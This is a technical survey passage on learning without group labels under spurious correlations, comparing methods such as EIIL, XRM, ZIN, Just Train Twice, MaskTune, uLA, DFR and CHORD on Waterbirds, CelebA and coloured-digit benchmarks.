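Lin and colleagues tested the argument on two image datasets. CMNIST, introduced by Arjovsky and colleagues, contains red and green handwritten digits and follows the process in which shape is stable. Lin and colleagues built its counterpart, MCOLOR, in which colour is stable. In both test sets, the spurious feature matches the class only 10% of the time.

One method they tested was EIIL, from Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel's *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020). EIIL starts from a reference model, usually one trained in the ordinary way. It then divides the training examples into two artificial environments, choosing the division that maximises IRM's penalty for the reference model. Finally, it trains a new model on those environments with IRM or a similar method.

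| Method | Environment labels | CMNIST test accuracy | MCOLOR test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Ordinary training on the stable feature alone | Not needed | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Only IRM, which had the true environments, did well on both datasets. Training accuracy did not reveal the problem, since ordinary training reached 86.4% on CMNIST and 86.3% on MCOLOR.

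The scores also suggest that each label-free method learned nearly the same model from both data sets. If a model follows shape on a fraction $q$ of the images where shape and colour disagree, its test accuracy in per cent should be about $10+65q$ on CMNIST and $85-75q$ on MCOLOR. The scores imply a $q$ of about 0.07 on both data sets for ordinary training, and of 0.88 and 0.90 for EIIL. Ordinary training therefore followed colour and EIIL followed shape, regardless of which feature was stable.

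The feature EIIL treats as stable depends on which feature the reference model uses. Here the reference model relies on colour, so EIIL tends to separate the images whose colour matches the class from those whose colour doesn't. In the joint distribution, shape matches the class in 0.6375/0.85 = 75% of the first group and 0.1125/0.15 = 75% of the second, so shape looks perfectly stable. If EIIL instead divided the images by whether their shape matched the class, colour would look just as stable, because it matches the class in 0.6375/0.75 = 85% of one group and 0.2125/0.25 = 85% of the other.

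Creager and colleagues had already found this dependence. They varied the share of wrong class labels in CMNIST, which controls how well shape predicts the class. When fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, shape predicted the class better than colour did, ordinary training did well and EIIL failed. When they gave EIIL a reference model hand-coded to use only colour, it worked at every share of wrong labels they tested.

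### Every label-free method needs an assumption

When two data sets are identical but need opposite answers, the data alone cannot determine which answer is right. A method without group labels therefore has to assume something about what spurious features are like. Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure, for example, rely on a first model's mistakes to reveal the spurious feature. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) assumes that a network learns spurious features before core ones. Other methods assume that examples with the same spurious feature form a cluster. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) describes choosing a proper assumption as the key challenge for methods without group labels. It assumes that a model becomes biased only when the spurious feature is easier to extract than the core one.

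Li and colleagues keep the encoder fixed in CHORD because they assume its features still contain enough information about the core feature to repair the model. This may well be true, but it doesn't determine which feature is the core one.

These assumptions are a form of human knowledge, but they take little effort to supply. The designer of the method makes one general judgement that everyone who uses the method relies on, and nobody has to label an image or name a background.

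Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, prove a similar impossibility for graphs, such as molecules. They propose an extra assumption, that the same feature, either the stable or the spurious one, correlates more strongly with the class in every environment. This doesn't seem to resolve Lin and colleagues' counterexample, although Chen and colleagues claim it does. Colour is the stronger feature in both environments of both processes: 80% and 90% against shape's 75% when shape is stable, and 85% against shape's 80% and 70% when colour is stable. Both processes therefore satisfy the assumption and still produce the same data. Chen and colleagues' guarantee also has a condition on how a helper model's right and wrong answers divide the training data, and the guarantee must depend heavily on that condition.

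### How well "learned first" works in practice

In *Discovering Environments with XRM*, Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) accept the impossibility result. They argue that the assumption that the feature a network learns fastest is spurious still holds for most real data sets, even though it can fail in general.

XRM (cross-risk minimisation) trains two networks, each on a random half of the training set. When one network confidently misclassifies an example from the other's half, XRM tends to replace the example's label with that network's prediction, which makes both networks rely more on the easy feature. After training, the examples that either network gets wrong form one inferred environment, and the rest form the other. XRM chooses its settings by counting changed labels, so this step needs no group labels either.

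On Waterbirds, Group DRO reached a WGA of 88.1% with XRM's groups and 86.5% with human group labels. Averaged over four common benchmarks, its WGA was 80.4% with XRM's groups and 80.5% with human labels. This is strong evidence that the assumption suits these benchmarks, but weaker evidence about new problems, because researchers chose the benchmarks partly for having an easy spurious feature. EIIL is more fragile in practice. In Pezeshki and colleagues' comparison, its WGA on Waterbirds fell from 78.7% to 64.5% when group labels weren't available for choosing settings.

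Pezeshki and colleagues also looked for cases where XRM fails, using four versions of the coloured digits. The versions form two pairs, and pooled training data can't distinguish the members of a pair:

| Match with the class in training | Stable feature | Ordinary training | XRM with Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 75%, colour 85% | Shape (CMNIST) | 37% | 71% |
| Shape 75%, colour 85% | Colour (MCOLOR) | 85% | 57% |
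| Shape 85%, colour 75% | Shape | 67% | 82% |
| Shape 85%, colour 75% | Colour | 75% | 40% |

XRM helped whenever shape was stable and hurt whenever colour was stable, regardless of which feature predicted the class better. The assumption implies this pattern, because colour is faster to learn. The exact figures need some caution, because something besides the pooled data, perhaps the choice of settings, probably differed between the runs. A model that scores 85% on MCOLOR must be following colour almost everywhere, so it would score about 10% on CMNIST instead of 37%.

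### Time, place and other side information

Lin and colleagues' remedy is to use information that is often recorded with the data, such as a photo's time or location. Their method, ZIN, learns to divide the examples into environments using only this side information $Z$. It searches for the division in which the model's features look least stable, while the model learns to rely on features that stay stable under every such division.

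This requires two conditions. Let $H(Y\mid X)$ be the uncertainty that remains about the class once $X$ is known, and let $\rho(Z)$ be a division into environments based on $Z$.

1. For every division, $H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)$. Once the stable features are known, the side information must add nothing about the class.
2. For each spurious feature $X_s^k$, some division gives $H(Y\mid X_s^k)-H(Y\mid X_s^k,\rho(Z))\ge C$ for a constant $C>0$. The feature's relation to the class must change somewhere along $Z$.

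A pelican is a waterbird in any year, so the date of a bird photograph would meet both conditions if the share of waterbirds photographed on water changed over the years. Lin and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions, these conditions are necessary and sufficient for ZIN to work. If the side information breaks condition 1, ZIN discards stable features, and if it breaks condition 2, ZIN keeps spurious ones. The proofs cover selecting features from a list and linear combinations of features, but not deep networks.

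In a test on satellite data, models trained on other continents classified land cover in Africa. Ordinary training reached 58.3%, EIIL reached 64.8%, and ZIN with latitude and longitude reached 66.1%. ZIN did worse with climate variables, at 62.5%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to climate being informative about land cover, which violates condition 1.

On CelebA, the task was to predict smiling, with gender as the spurious feature. Ordinary training scored 47.6% in the worst test environment. ZIN scored the same with one other attribute as side information, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven, while IRM reached 75.0% using gender itself. ZIN's attributes, such as "young" and "eyeglasses", are themselves human annotations. Someone also has to judge whether condition 1 holds, because checking it requires already knowing the stable features.

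*Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tries to remove that judgement. Its method, TIVA, searches the input for features that are statistically independent of the class and uses them as side information. It scored 60.3% on the same CelebA test with no extra annotations. This is consistent with the impossibility result, because TIVA assumes that such features exist, that every spurious feature's relation to the class varies with them, and that independence in the data reflects the causal structure rather than effects that happen to cancel out. In the coloured-digit example, neither shape nor colour is independent of the class, so TIVA has no feature to select.

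Even true environment labels may not be enough. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that the practical version of IRM can fail on coloured digits, most clearly when colour is the stable feature. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, show that the stable features can't be identified, even with unlimited data, if the spurious ones behave the same way in every environment. In one of their models, halving the difference between environments quadruples the number of examples needed, so data from a few very different hospitals could be more useful than data from many similar ones. They also construct cases where an exhaustive search would find the stable feature from a moderate number of examples, but no fast algorithm could. This is a worst-case result that relies on an unproven assumption that a related search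 problem is hard.

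## Just Train Twice: using a first model's errors in place of group labels

A model that relies on backgrounds will mostly misclassify birds that appear on an unexpected background. Its errors can therefore serve as rough group labels, without anyone having to identify the background as the problem. Lin and colleagues' theorem means that such a method needs some assumption, and here it is that the first model has learned the spurious feature rather than the core one.

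In a two-class problem, let $\rho$ be the share of training examples whose spurious feature matches the class. Suppose the first model gives the answer that the spurious feature suggests, except in a fraction $\epsilon$ of cases. It then misclassifies a fraction $\epsilon$ of the matching examples and $1-\epsilon$ of the bias-conflicting ones. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, use Bayes' rule to derive the share of its errors that are bias-conflicting:

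$$P(\text{conflicting}\mid\text{error})=\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho+(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With $\rho=0.95$, as in Waterbirds, and $\epsilon=0.02$, bias-conflicting examples make up 72% of the first model's errors, compared with 5% of the training set. This share falls quickly as the first model follows the shortcut less closely, reaching half at $\epsilon=0.05$.

### Learning from Failure

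In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained two networks side by side, one to be biased and one to correct for the bias. They started from two observations about coloured digits. First, the correlation between digit and colour harmed a network trained to name the digit, but not one trained to name the colour. When 99% of the training digits had their usual colour, the network naming digits scored 50.3% on balanced test images, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased data. Second, that network fitted the images with the usual colour first. Its loss on the other images rose at the start and fell only once the loss on the majority was near zero.

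The biased network uses a loss that exaggerates this early preference. If $p$ is the probability it gives to the right class, the loss is $(1-p^q)/q$, where $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. Its gradient is $p^q$ times the gradient of the usual loss, so examples that the network already gets right count for more. The second network uses the usual loss, but weights each example by

$$W(x)=\frac{\ell_B(x)}{\ell_B(x)+\ell_D(x)}$$

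where $\ell_B$ and $\ell_D$ are the usual losses of the biased and the second network. Suppose the biased network gives the right class of a bias-conflicting image a probability of 5%, and the second network gives it 50%. The losses are 3.0 and 0.69, and the weight is 0.81. For a matching image with probabilities of 99% and 70%, the weight is only 0.03.

With 99.5% of the training digits in their usual colour, the method raised accuracy on balanced test images from 35.3% to 63.4%. Group DRO, which used the colour labels, reached 59.7%. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on some human input, describing their observations about training as "a cheaper, yet generic form of human knowledge".

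### Training twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, replaced the paired networks with two ordinary training runs:

1. Train a first model in the ordinary way, but only for $T$ epochs.
2. Collect the training examples it misclassifies. These form the error set $E$.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in $E$ $\lambda$ times and every other example once.
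4. Train a final model on this set in the ordinary way.

The second run minimises

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i),\qquad w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda & \text{if example } i \text{ is in } E\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With $\lambda=1$ this is ordinary training. The price of the method is a second training run and two extra settings, $T$ and $\lambda$.

An invented error set for Waterbirds shows what the upweighting does. Suppose the first model makes 240 errors, 210 of them on bias-conflicting images, and $\lambda$ is 20:

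| Group | Training images | Errors (invented) | Effective number in the second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 20 | 3,878 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 160 | 3,224 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 50 | 1,006 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 10 | 1,247 |

For waterbirds on land, for example, the effective number is 6 + 20 × 50 = 1,006. In the original training set, 85% of the images with a water background show a waterbird, compared with 2% of those with a land background. After upweighting, the figures are 28% and 21%, so the background is only weakly related to the class.

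### Results from 2021

Liu and colleagues tested the method with a ResNet-50 on images and with BERT, a text transformer, on sentences. Besides MultiNLI, they used CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not, where toxicity correlates with mentions of groups such as Muslims or women. The worst-group accuracies were:

| Data set | $T$ | $\lambda$ | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
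|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60 | 100 | 72.6% | 78.0% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 1 | 50 | 47.2% | 77.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 2 | 6 | 67.9% | 70.2% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 2 | 6 | 57.4% | 58.8% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

On average, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and Group DRO. Average accuracy fell, with the largest drop on CelebA, from 95.6% to 88.0%.

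### What the error sets contained

Liu and colleagues then used the group labels to look inside the error sets. On Waterbirds, the first model had misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, the worst group, and these made up 19.1% of the error set. Their published rates for all four groups imply roughly the following composition:

| Group | Images in the error set | Share of the error set |
|---|---|---|
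| Landbirds on land | 4 | 1% |
| Landbirds on water | 68 | 26% |
| Waterbirds on land | 49 | 19% |
| Waterbirds on water | 136 | 53% |

About 46% of the errors were bias-conflicting, compared with 72% in Garg and colleagues' example. More than half were waterbirds on water, where the background matches the class. Liu and colleagues suspect that class imbalance is the cause, because only 23% of the training images show waterbirds. The formula doesn't account for class imbalance, since it gives every matching example the same chance of error.

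When Liu and colleagues removed the apparently misplaced waterbirds on water from the error set, WGA fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, probably because this reverses the shortcut. With $\lambda=100$ and the full error set, the effective share of waterbirds is about 68% among images with water and 56% among those with land. Without the waterbirds on water in the error set, the share among images with water drops to about 13%, so water becomes evidence for a landbird.

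The particular images mattered much less. Swapping each one for a random image from the same group lowered performance by only 0.7 points. The error set therefore seems to work by changing the group proportions rather than by containing especially informative images.

On CelebA, the error set fit the simple account even less well. Blond men made up 9.4% of it, about ten times their share of the training set, but about 76% were blond women, who fit the correlation. On CivilComments, toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, whichever group they mentioned, and non-toxic ones were less than a tenth as common. The method was therefore close to class balancing there, and Liu and colleagues note that simple class balancing also matches Group DRO on that data set. MultiNLI had the least enriched error set, with the worst group's share rising only from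 1.0% to 2.2%. The method also closed the smallest part of the gap there, about half.

### Mislabelled examples and models without errors

A first model also misclassifies examples whose labels are wrong. Suppose 5% of the Waterbirds labels were wrong at random and the first model followed the background perfectly. Half of its 456 errors would be correctly labelled bias-conflicting images, and the other half would be mislabelled images. Upweighting these errors would teach the final model the wrong labels as strongly as the right ones. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to all methods that select examples by their loss. Li and colleagues add that errors can reflect the ordinary difficulty of a task, as with a blurred or half-hidden bird.

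Wrong labels are a problem in Waterbirds. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, found that some landbirds were labelled as waterbirds because their species had similar names, and that some background photographs already contained another bird. After they fixed the labels and removed the images with conflicting birds, ordinary training reached a WGA of 80.8%. Sagawa and colleagues had reported 60% on the original data, and Liu and colleagues 72.6%. Differences in training may explain part of this increase, but some of the apparent reliance on backgrounds was probably due to label error.

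The opposite problem is a first model that makes too few errors. If it fits every training image, as Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 did, the error set is empty and the second run is ordinary training. Liu and colleagues avoid this by stopping the first model early and, on the image data, by penalising large parameters. On Waterbirds, WGA was high when the first run lasted 40 to 60 epochs and fell when it was much shorter or longer. Pezeshki and colleagues' method, XRM, avoids the problem by looking for errors on examples that a network hasn't trained on.

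### The group labels used to choose settings

Just Train Twice requires choosing when to stop the first run and how strongly to upweight its errors. Liu and colleagues chose both, along with the learning rate and the parameter penalty, by WGA on a validation set with group labels. They therefore used group labels to select the final model from the many they trained, which is the main objection to calling the method unsupervised.

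A comparison table by Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, shows how much this matters. It lists Just Train Twice on CelebA at 81.1% with validation group labels and 40.6% without. They credit the lower figure to Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, who give it in their own comparison table. But the same number is already in Liu and colleagues' paper, in an experiment that selected settings by average validation accuracy instead of WGA:

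| Method | Waterbirds, by WGA | Waterbirds, by average | CelebA, by WGA | CelebA, by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

The figure in the 2026 table is therefore almost certainly a 2021 measurement that two later papers repeated, not a new replication. Both later papers list an average accuracy of 88.0% beside it, but that is the average for the 81.1% model and probably not for the 40.6% model.

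The same tables can make ordinary training look better than it should. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues and Tsirigotis and colleagues both list its 47.2% on CelebA as a result without group labels. That figure also comes from Liu and colleagues, who used validation group labels to choose the settings for ordinary training too. The 40.6% and 47.2% therefore don't show that Just Train Twice is worse than ordinary training when neither has labels.

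Average accuracy is a poor basis for choosing training settings on CelebA because only 182 of the 19,867 validation images show blond men. A model that misclassified all of them would lose less than one percentage point. Liu and colleagues also found that choosing by average accuracy usually led to longer training and a weaker penalty on large parameters. Both make it easier for a network to memorise the rare examples.

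The drop to 62.5% on Waterbirds is more surprising, because a raw average over its balanced validation set should expose a shortcut. Liu and colleagues probably weighted the average by each group's share of the training set, as Sagawa and colleagues do, so bias-conflicting images counted for only 5% of the score. Their 97.3% test average for ordinary training fits this explanation, because the group accuracies imply a raw average of only about 86%.

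One reply to the objection is that the method needs very few group labels. When Liu and colleagues cut the Waterbirds validation set to a tenth, or 119 images, WGA was still 86.9%, though it fell to 76.0% with a twentieth. On CelebA, 993 images were enough. Labelling 119 images takes little time, so the effort is a weak argument against the method. A stronger one is that someone must know which feature to label, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. For example, hospital staff who don't know that their scanner leaves a mark on the images can't label them for that mark.

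### MaskTune

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues proposed MaskTune, which needs no group labels at any stage. It first trains a model normally and computes a heat map for each training image, which estimates how much each region contributed to the model's answer. It then blanks out the regions whose heat is more than two standard deviations above the image's mean. Finally, it trains the model on the masked images for one more epoch at a low learning rate, so that the model has to find other evidence for the class.

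MaskTune reached a WGA of 78.0% on CelebA, close to the 81.1% that Just Train Twice reached with validation labels. On the corrected Waterbirds data it reached 86.4%, compared with 80.8% for ordinary training and 89.3% for Group DRO. Later tables, including those by Tsirigotis and colleagues and by Luo and colleagues, list the 86.4% alongside results on the original, uncorrected data, which probably makes MaskTune look better than it should by comparison.

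The method hides the first feature whether or not it is spurious, and relies on the model to learn a wider range of evidence. This can remove useful information when the first feature is the bird itself. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also expect the method to fail when the spurious feature is a slight change to every pixel, such as a colour cast from a particular camera, because there is no region to mask.

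### Unsupervised logit adjustment

Tsirigotis and colleagues reply to the objection about validation labels with a method called unsupervised logit adjustment (uLA). It uses a biased model both to correct the training of a second model and to choose that second model's settings.

The biased model consists of an encoder and a linear head. The encoder first learns, without class labels, to recognise altered versions of the same training image. It then stays fixed while the head learns to predict the classes. A linear head on a fixed encoder has too little capacity to memorise the rare examples, so its mistakes should remain informative. On Waterbirds, Tsirigotis and colleagues instead started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, as earlier methods had.

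Let $b(x)$ be the biased model's answer for image $x$, and let $\hat P(y\mid b)$ be an estimate, from the training data, of how often the true class is $y$ when the biased answer is $b$. The second model starts from the same encoder and trains all its parameters with the probabilities

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\exp\big(h_\theta(x)_y+\eta\log\hat P(y\mid b(x))\big)$$

where $h_\theta(x)_y$ is its score for class $y$ and $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. After training, the method drops the second term and uses only $h_\theta$.

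Suppose the biased model's predictions matched the Waterbirds backgrounds exactly. Of the 3,554 training images on land, 56 show waterbirds, so $\hat P(\text{waterbird}\mid\text{land})$ is 1.6%. With $\eta=1$, the added term lowers the waterbird score by about 4.1 relative to the landbird score. Even if $h_\theta$ scores the two classes equally, the combined model gives "landbird" a probability of 98.4%. A landbird on land then produces almost no gradient, while a waterbird on land produces a large one. Because the added term accounts for the background during training, learning the background would barely reduce the loss, and $h_\theta$ has to rely on the bird.

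For model selection, the biased answers replace the missing group labels. The method sorts the validation examples by their true class and their biased answer, which gives $K^2$ cells for $K$ classes, and computes the accuracy in each cell:

$$\text{Score}=\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y,b}\text{Acc}_{y,b}$$

On Waterbirds and CelebA, Tsirigotis and colleagues chose the learning rate, $\eta$ and the stopping time using the lowest cell accuracy instead of the mean.

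uLA's worst-group accuracy was 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA. Just Train Twice reached 86.7% and 81.1%, but needed validation group labels to do so. The CelebA result is more convincing because CelebA's validation set is as skewed as its training set, so uLA couldn't have benefited from a balanced validation set. It also varied more, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points over five runs. Li and colleagues' 2026 comparison table lists uLA as using validation group labels, which contradicts Tsirigotis and colleagues' description of their method.

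How well this selection rule works depends on the biased model. On a set of corrupted photographs, Tsirigotis and colleagues compared the rule's scores with the true group-balanced accuracies across many settings. The correlation was 0.82 when the biased model used the self-supervised encoder and 0.69 when it learned everything from class labels. A model of the second kind can fit the whole training set, in which case its answers nearly match the true classes and the score becomes ordinary validation accuracy.

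#### Combinations missing from the training data

Upweighting can't help a group that has no training examples. To test this case, Tsirigotis and colleagues used photographs of a robot arm holding a coloured object. The task was to name the object's shape, and each shape appeared in only some of the six colours during training. The test set contained every combination equally often:

| Colours per shape in training | Share of test combinations seen | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | uLA |
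|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 31.2% | 59.6% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 47.7% | 48.9% | 46.0% | 80.5% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 71.9% | 67.8% | 69.7% | 91.1% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 83.1% | 83.3% | 82.2% | 98.1% |

The first three methods' accuracies almost equal the share of combinations seen, which is what a model would score if it classified those correctly and failed on nearly all the others. Even true group labels didn't help Group DRO, because it had no examples of the missing groups to weight.

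uLA did much better, but the logit adjustment doesn't deserve the credit. Tsirigotis and colleagues compared it with a version that used the true colour labels and found a large gap, so the biased model hadn't recovered the colours well. They attribute the improvement on this test to the self-supervised pretraining.

### Model selection in recent work

*Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) already described a way to choose a model using inferred groups. It divides the validation set by clusters found in the training data and chooses settings by accuracy on those clusters. More recent methods have developed this idea or tried to avoid model selection altogether.

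Garg and colleagues build a tree that puts the examples a first model classifies correctly and those it misclassifies in separate branches. They assign each validation example to the branch that the model predicts for it, and use the lowest accuracy of any branch to decide when to stop adding levels. They report that this score tracks the true worst-group accuracy (WGA) closely on their benchmarks. The two measures differ slightly, because the score is based on how often a branch's implied class is correct, whereas WGA is based on how often the model classifies a group's members correctly.

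Luo and colleagues lack balanced data, so their method, SAGE, generates it. SAGE clusters the training images by their features and adapts an image generator to produce pictures of each cluster. After merging nearly identical clusters, it retrains the last layer of a classifier on the same number of synthetic images from each. The full method reached a WGA of 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA without group labels. But in a test of the synthetic set alone on Waterbirds, WGA was 84.1%, 88.6% and 85.9% with 8, 12 and 16 images per cluster, so someone still has to choose that number.

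Fixed settings remove the need to choose only if the same values work on every data set. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) introduces AFR, which has a setting $\gamma$ that controls how strongly it upweights examples on which the first model does poorly. Without tuning, $\gamma=8$ gave a WGA of 84.1% on Waterbirds and 61.0% on CelebA, while $\gamma=2$ gave 76.2% and 81.1%. Most of these results were better than ordinary training, but no value was best on both data sets. Li and colleagues also avoid selecting a checkpoint by always using the model from the last epoch, but they retrain its last layer on the validation images, which in Waterbirds are balanced by background.

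Jo and colleagues accept the need for some group labels and use them more directly. They build a reference set from labelled validation images, giving more weight to the rare groups, then weight each training example by how well it matches that set. This method does not depend on a first model's errors, but someone must still know the spurious feature in advance.

Group labels don't guarantee a good choice of model either. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes validation sets with so few minority-group examples that accuracy on those groups became unreliable. In one case there were only two, so a long search over settings could select a model that classified both correctly by chance but generalised poorly.

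## CHORD: retraining the last layer on examples found without group labels

An encoder may represent a bird well even when the last layer relies on the background to classify it. Replacing the last layer can then be enough, and this takes much less compute than retraining the whole network. Kirichenko and colleagues showed that this works when the new layer is trained on equal numbers of examples from every group, but someone has to label those groups. CHORD, which Li and colleagues published in November 2026, tries to find suitable examples without group labels.

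### Deep Feature Reweighting

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) is a form of last-layer retraining with three steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Take held-out examples with group labels and cut the groups to equal size, as SUBG does.
3. Discard the old head and fit a new one to the features of this balanced set.

The full Waterbirds validation set provides 133 images per group, or 532 in total. That is few for a ResNet-50, whose encoder turns each image into 2,048 features, so Kirichenko and colleagues add a penalty that sets many of the head's weights to zero. They also fit ten heads on different random subsets and average them.

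DFR can only work if the encoder has learned the core feature. The grey-background test suggested that it had. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated that test with a network that had seen no bias-conflicting images in training. Its WGA was 38.4% on the original test backgrounds and 94% on grey ones, where a network trained on balanced backgrounds reached 94.7%. However, both networks started from ImageNet pretraining, which may have supplied many of the bird features they had learned.

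A second test used a network that had not been pretrained. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a harder object, such as a car or a truck, in its bottom half. The bottom half determined the class, but the digit matched the class in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. At 100%, the network's WGA was 0%. A new head could still recover the harder object from the features with high accuracy in every version except cars and trucks at 100%.

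On the standard benchmarks, DFR raised WGA from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. These scores are close to those of Group DRO, which needs group labels for the whole training set.

### Neurons that mix core and spurious features

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested DFR on photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign images show a coloured patch attached to the skin, and none of the malignant ones do. To create the missing group, they pasted patches onto 60 malignant validation images and 479 malignant test images. The accuracies were:

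| Group | Ordinary training | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that was worst before retraining. Benign lesions without a patch were the worst group after retraining, so by the usual definition worst-group accuracy rose to 77.7%.

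The patch made almost no difference to the ordinary model's accuracy on malignant lesions. The model may therefore do poorly on these lesions more because they are rare, at 12% of the training images, than because of the patches. After DFR, accuracy with and without a patch differed by 13 points for malignant lesions and 18 points for benign ones, so the new head still seems sensitive to patches. One possible reason is that pasted patches look different from real ones, which would make them a clue to malignancy.

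Le and colleagues also used heat maps to examine individual neurons, meaning single entries of the feature vector. Some neurons responded mainly to patches or other irrelevant areas, some to the lesion, and some to both. One neuron that responded to both did so mainly to the lesion when there was no patch, and mainly to the patch when there was one.

A linear head can only change how much such a neuron counts. If the neuron added the two signals, the head could subtract the patch using another neuron that responds to patches alone. But the head can't correct a neuron that switches from one signal to the other. The evidence for these mixed neurons comes from heat maps of a few images, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that such maps may be inaccurate. If mixed neurons are common, though, a new head won't be enough, however well someone chooses its training data.

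### Replacing the group labels

Several methods are designed to work without the group labels that DFR needs. GEORGE (Sohoni et al., 2020) assumes that examples with the same spurious feature form a cluster within their class. It clusters an ordinary model's features and uses the clusters as the groups for Group DRO. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) reports such clusters on CelebA, matching attributes such as having a beard. However, GEORGE performed poorly on CelebA. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) lists its WGA as 52.4% there and 76.2% on Waterbirds.

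AFR, the method from *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, trains the network on 80% of the training set and refits the head on the remaining 20%. It gives each example the weight

$$\mu_i\propto\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the first model gives to the right class and $\beta_{y_i}$ corrects for the size of the class. With $\gamma=4.4$, an example with a probability of 5% counts about 63 times as much as one from the same class with 99%. On Waterbirds, this gave each group between 15% and 31% of the total weight, although the groups' shares of the training images range from 1% to 73%. The published results still depend on group-labelled validation data for choosing $\gamma$.

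*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) starts from examples of different classes that a model predicts to be the same class. If the model classifies both a gull and a sparrow as waterbirds, the two pictures may share something irrelevant, such as water. The method finds a few directions in feature space that are enough to reproduce the shared prediction. It then trains a new head to classify well from the full features but badly from their components along those directions. Even random directions helped somewhat on chest X-rays, so some of the benefit doesn't depend on finding the shortcut.

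Evidential Alignment, Ye and colleagues' own method, first trains a head to output an amount of evidence $e_k\ge 0$ for each of $K$ classes. The model's uncertainty about an example is

$$u=\frac{K}{\sum_k (e_k+1)}$$

A second round of training gives correctly classified examples a weight of 1 and misclassified ones a weight of $u$, which can't exceed 1. The formula as printed therefore never gives an error more weight than a correct answer, although Ye and colleagues describe it as upweighting the errors. They also sample the classes equally and keep the new head close to the previous one, and these steps may account for much of the improvement.

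### How CHORD chooses its examples

CHORD uses several encoders because a background that is hard to separate from other variation in one encoder's features may stand out in another's. To correct a ResNet-50 image classifier (the target model), Li and colleagues add six pretrained encoders: DINO, SimCLR, Barlow Twins, SwAV, CLIP and BLIP. They also consider a copy of the target's own features, rescaled to reduce the influence of directions that vary a lot within a class. CHORD uses this copy only if a test shows that it adds enough evidence.

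#### Splitting each class

Each encoder $v$ gives example $i$ a feature vector $z_i^{(v)}$ and computes a centre $\mu_k^{(v)}$ for every class $k$ by averaging the vectors of its examples. It then compares each example's distance from its own class centre with its distance from the nearest other centre:

$$d_i^{(v)}=\lVert z_i^{(v)}-\mu_{y_i}^{(v)}\rVert^2-\min_{k\neq y_i}\lVert z_i^{(v)}-\mu_k^{(v)}\rVert^2$$

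If $d_i^{(v)}$ is positive, the example is closer to another class and counts as an outlier.

For a small example, suppose an image has only two features. The background is +2 for water and −2 for land, and the bird is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. If nine of ten waterbirds are on water, their centre is (1.6, 1). If the landbirds mirror this, their centre is (−1.6, −1). Then:

| Image | Features | Squared distance from waterbird centre | Squared distance from landbird centre | $d$ |
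|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (2, 1) | 0.16 | 16.96 | −16.8 |
| Waterbird on land | (−2, 1) | 12.96 | 4.16 | 8.8 |

The waterbird on land is an outlier, as intended. With a weaker background signal of ±1, the centres would be (0.8, 1) and (−0.8, −1). The same bird would then have $d=3.24-4.04=-0.8$, and the rule would miss it.

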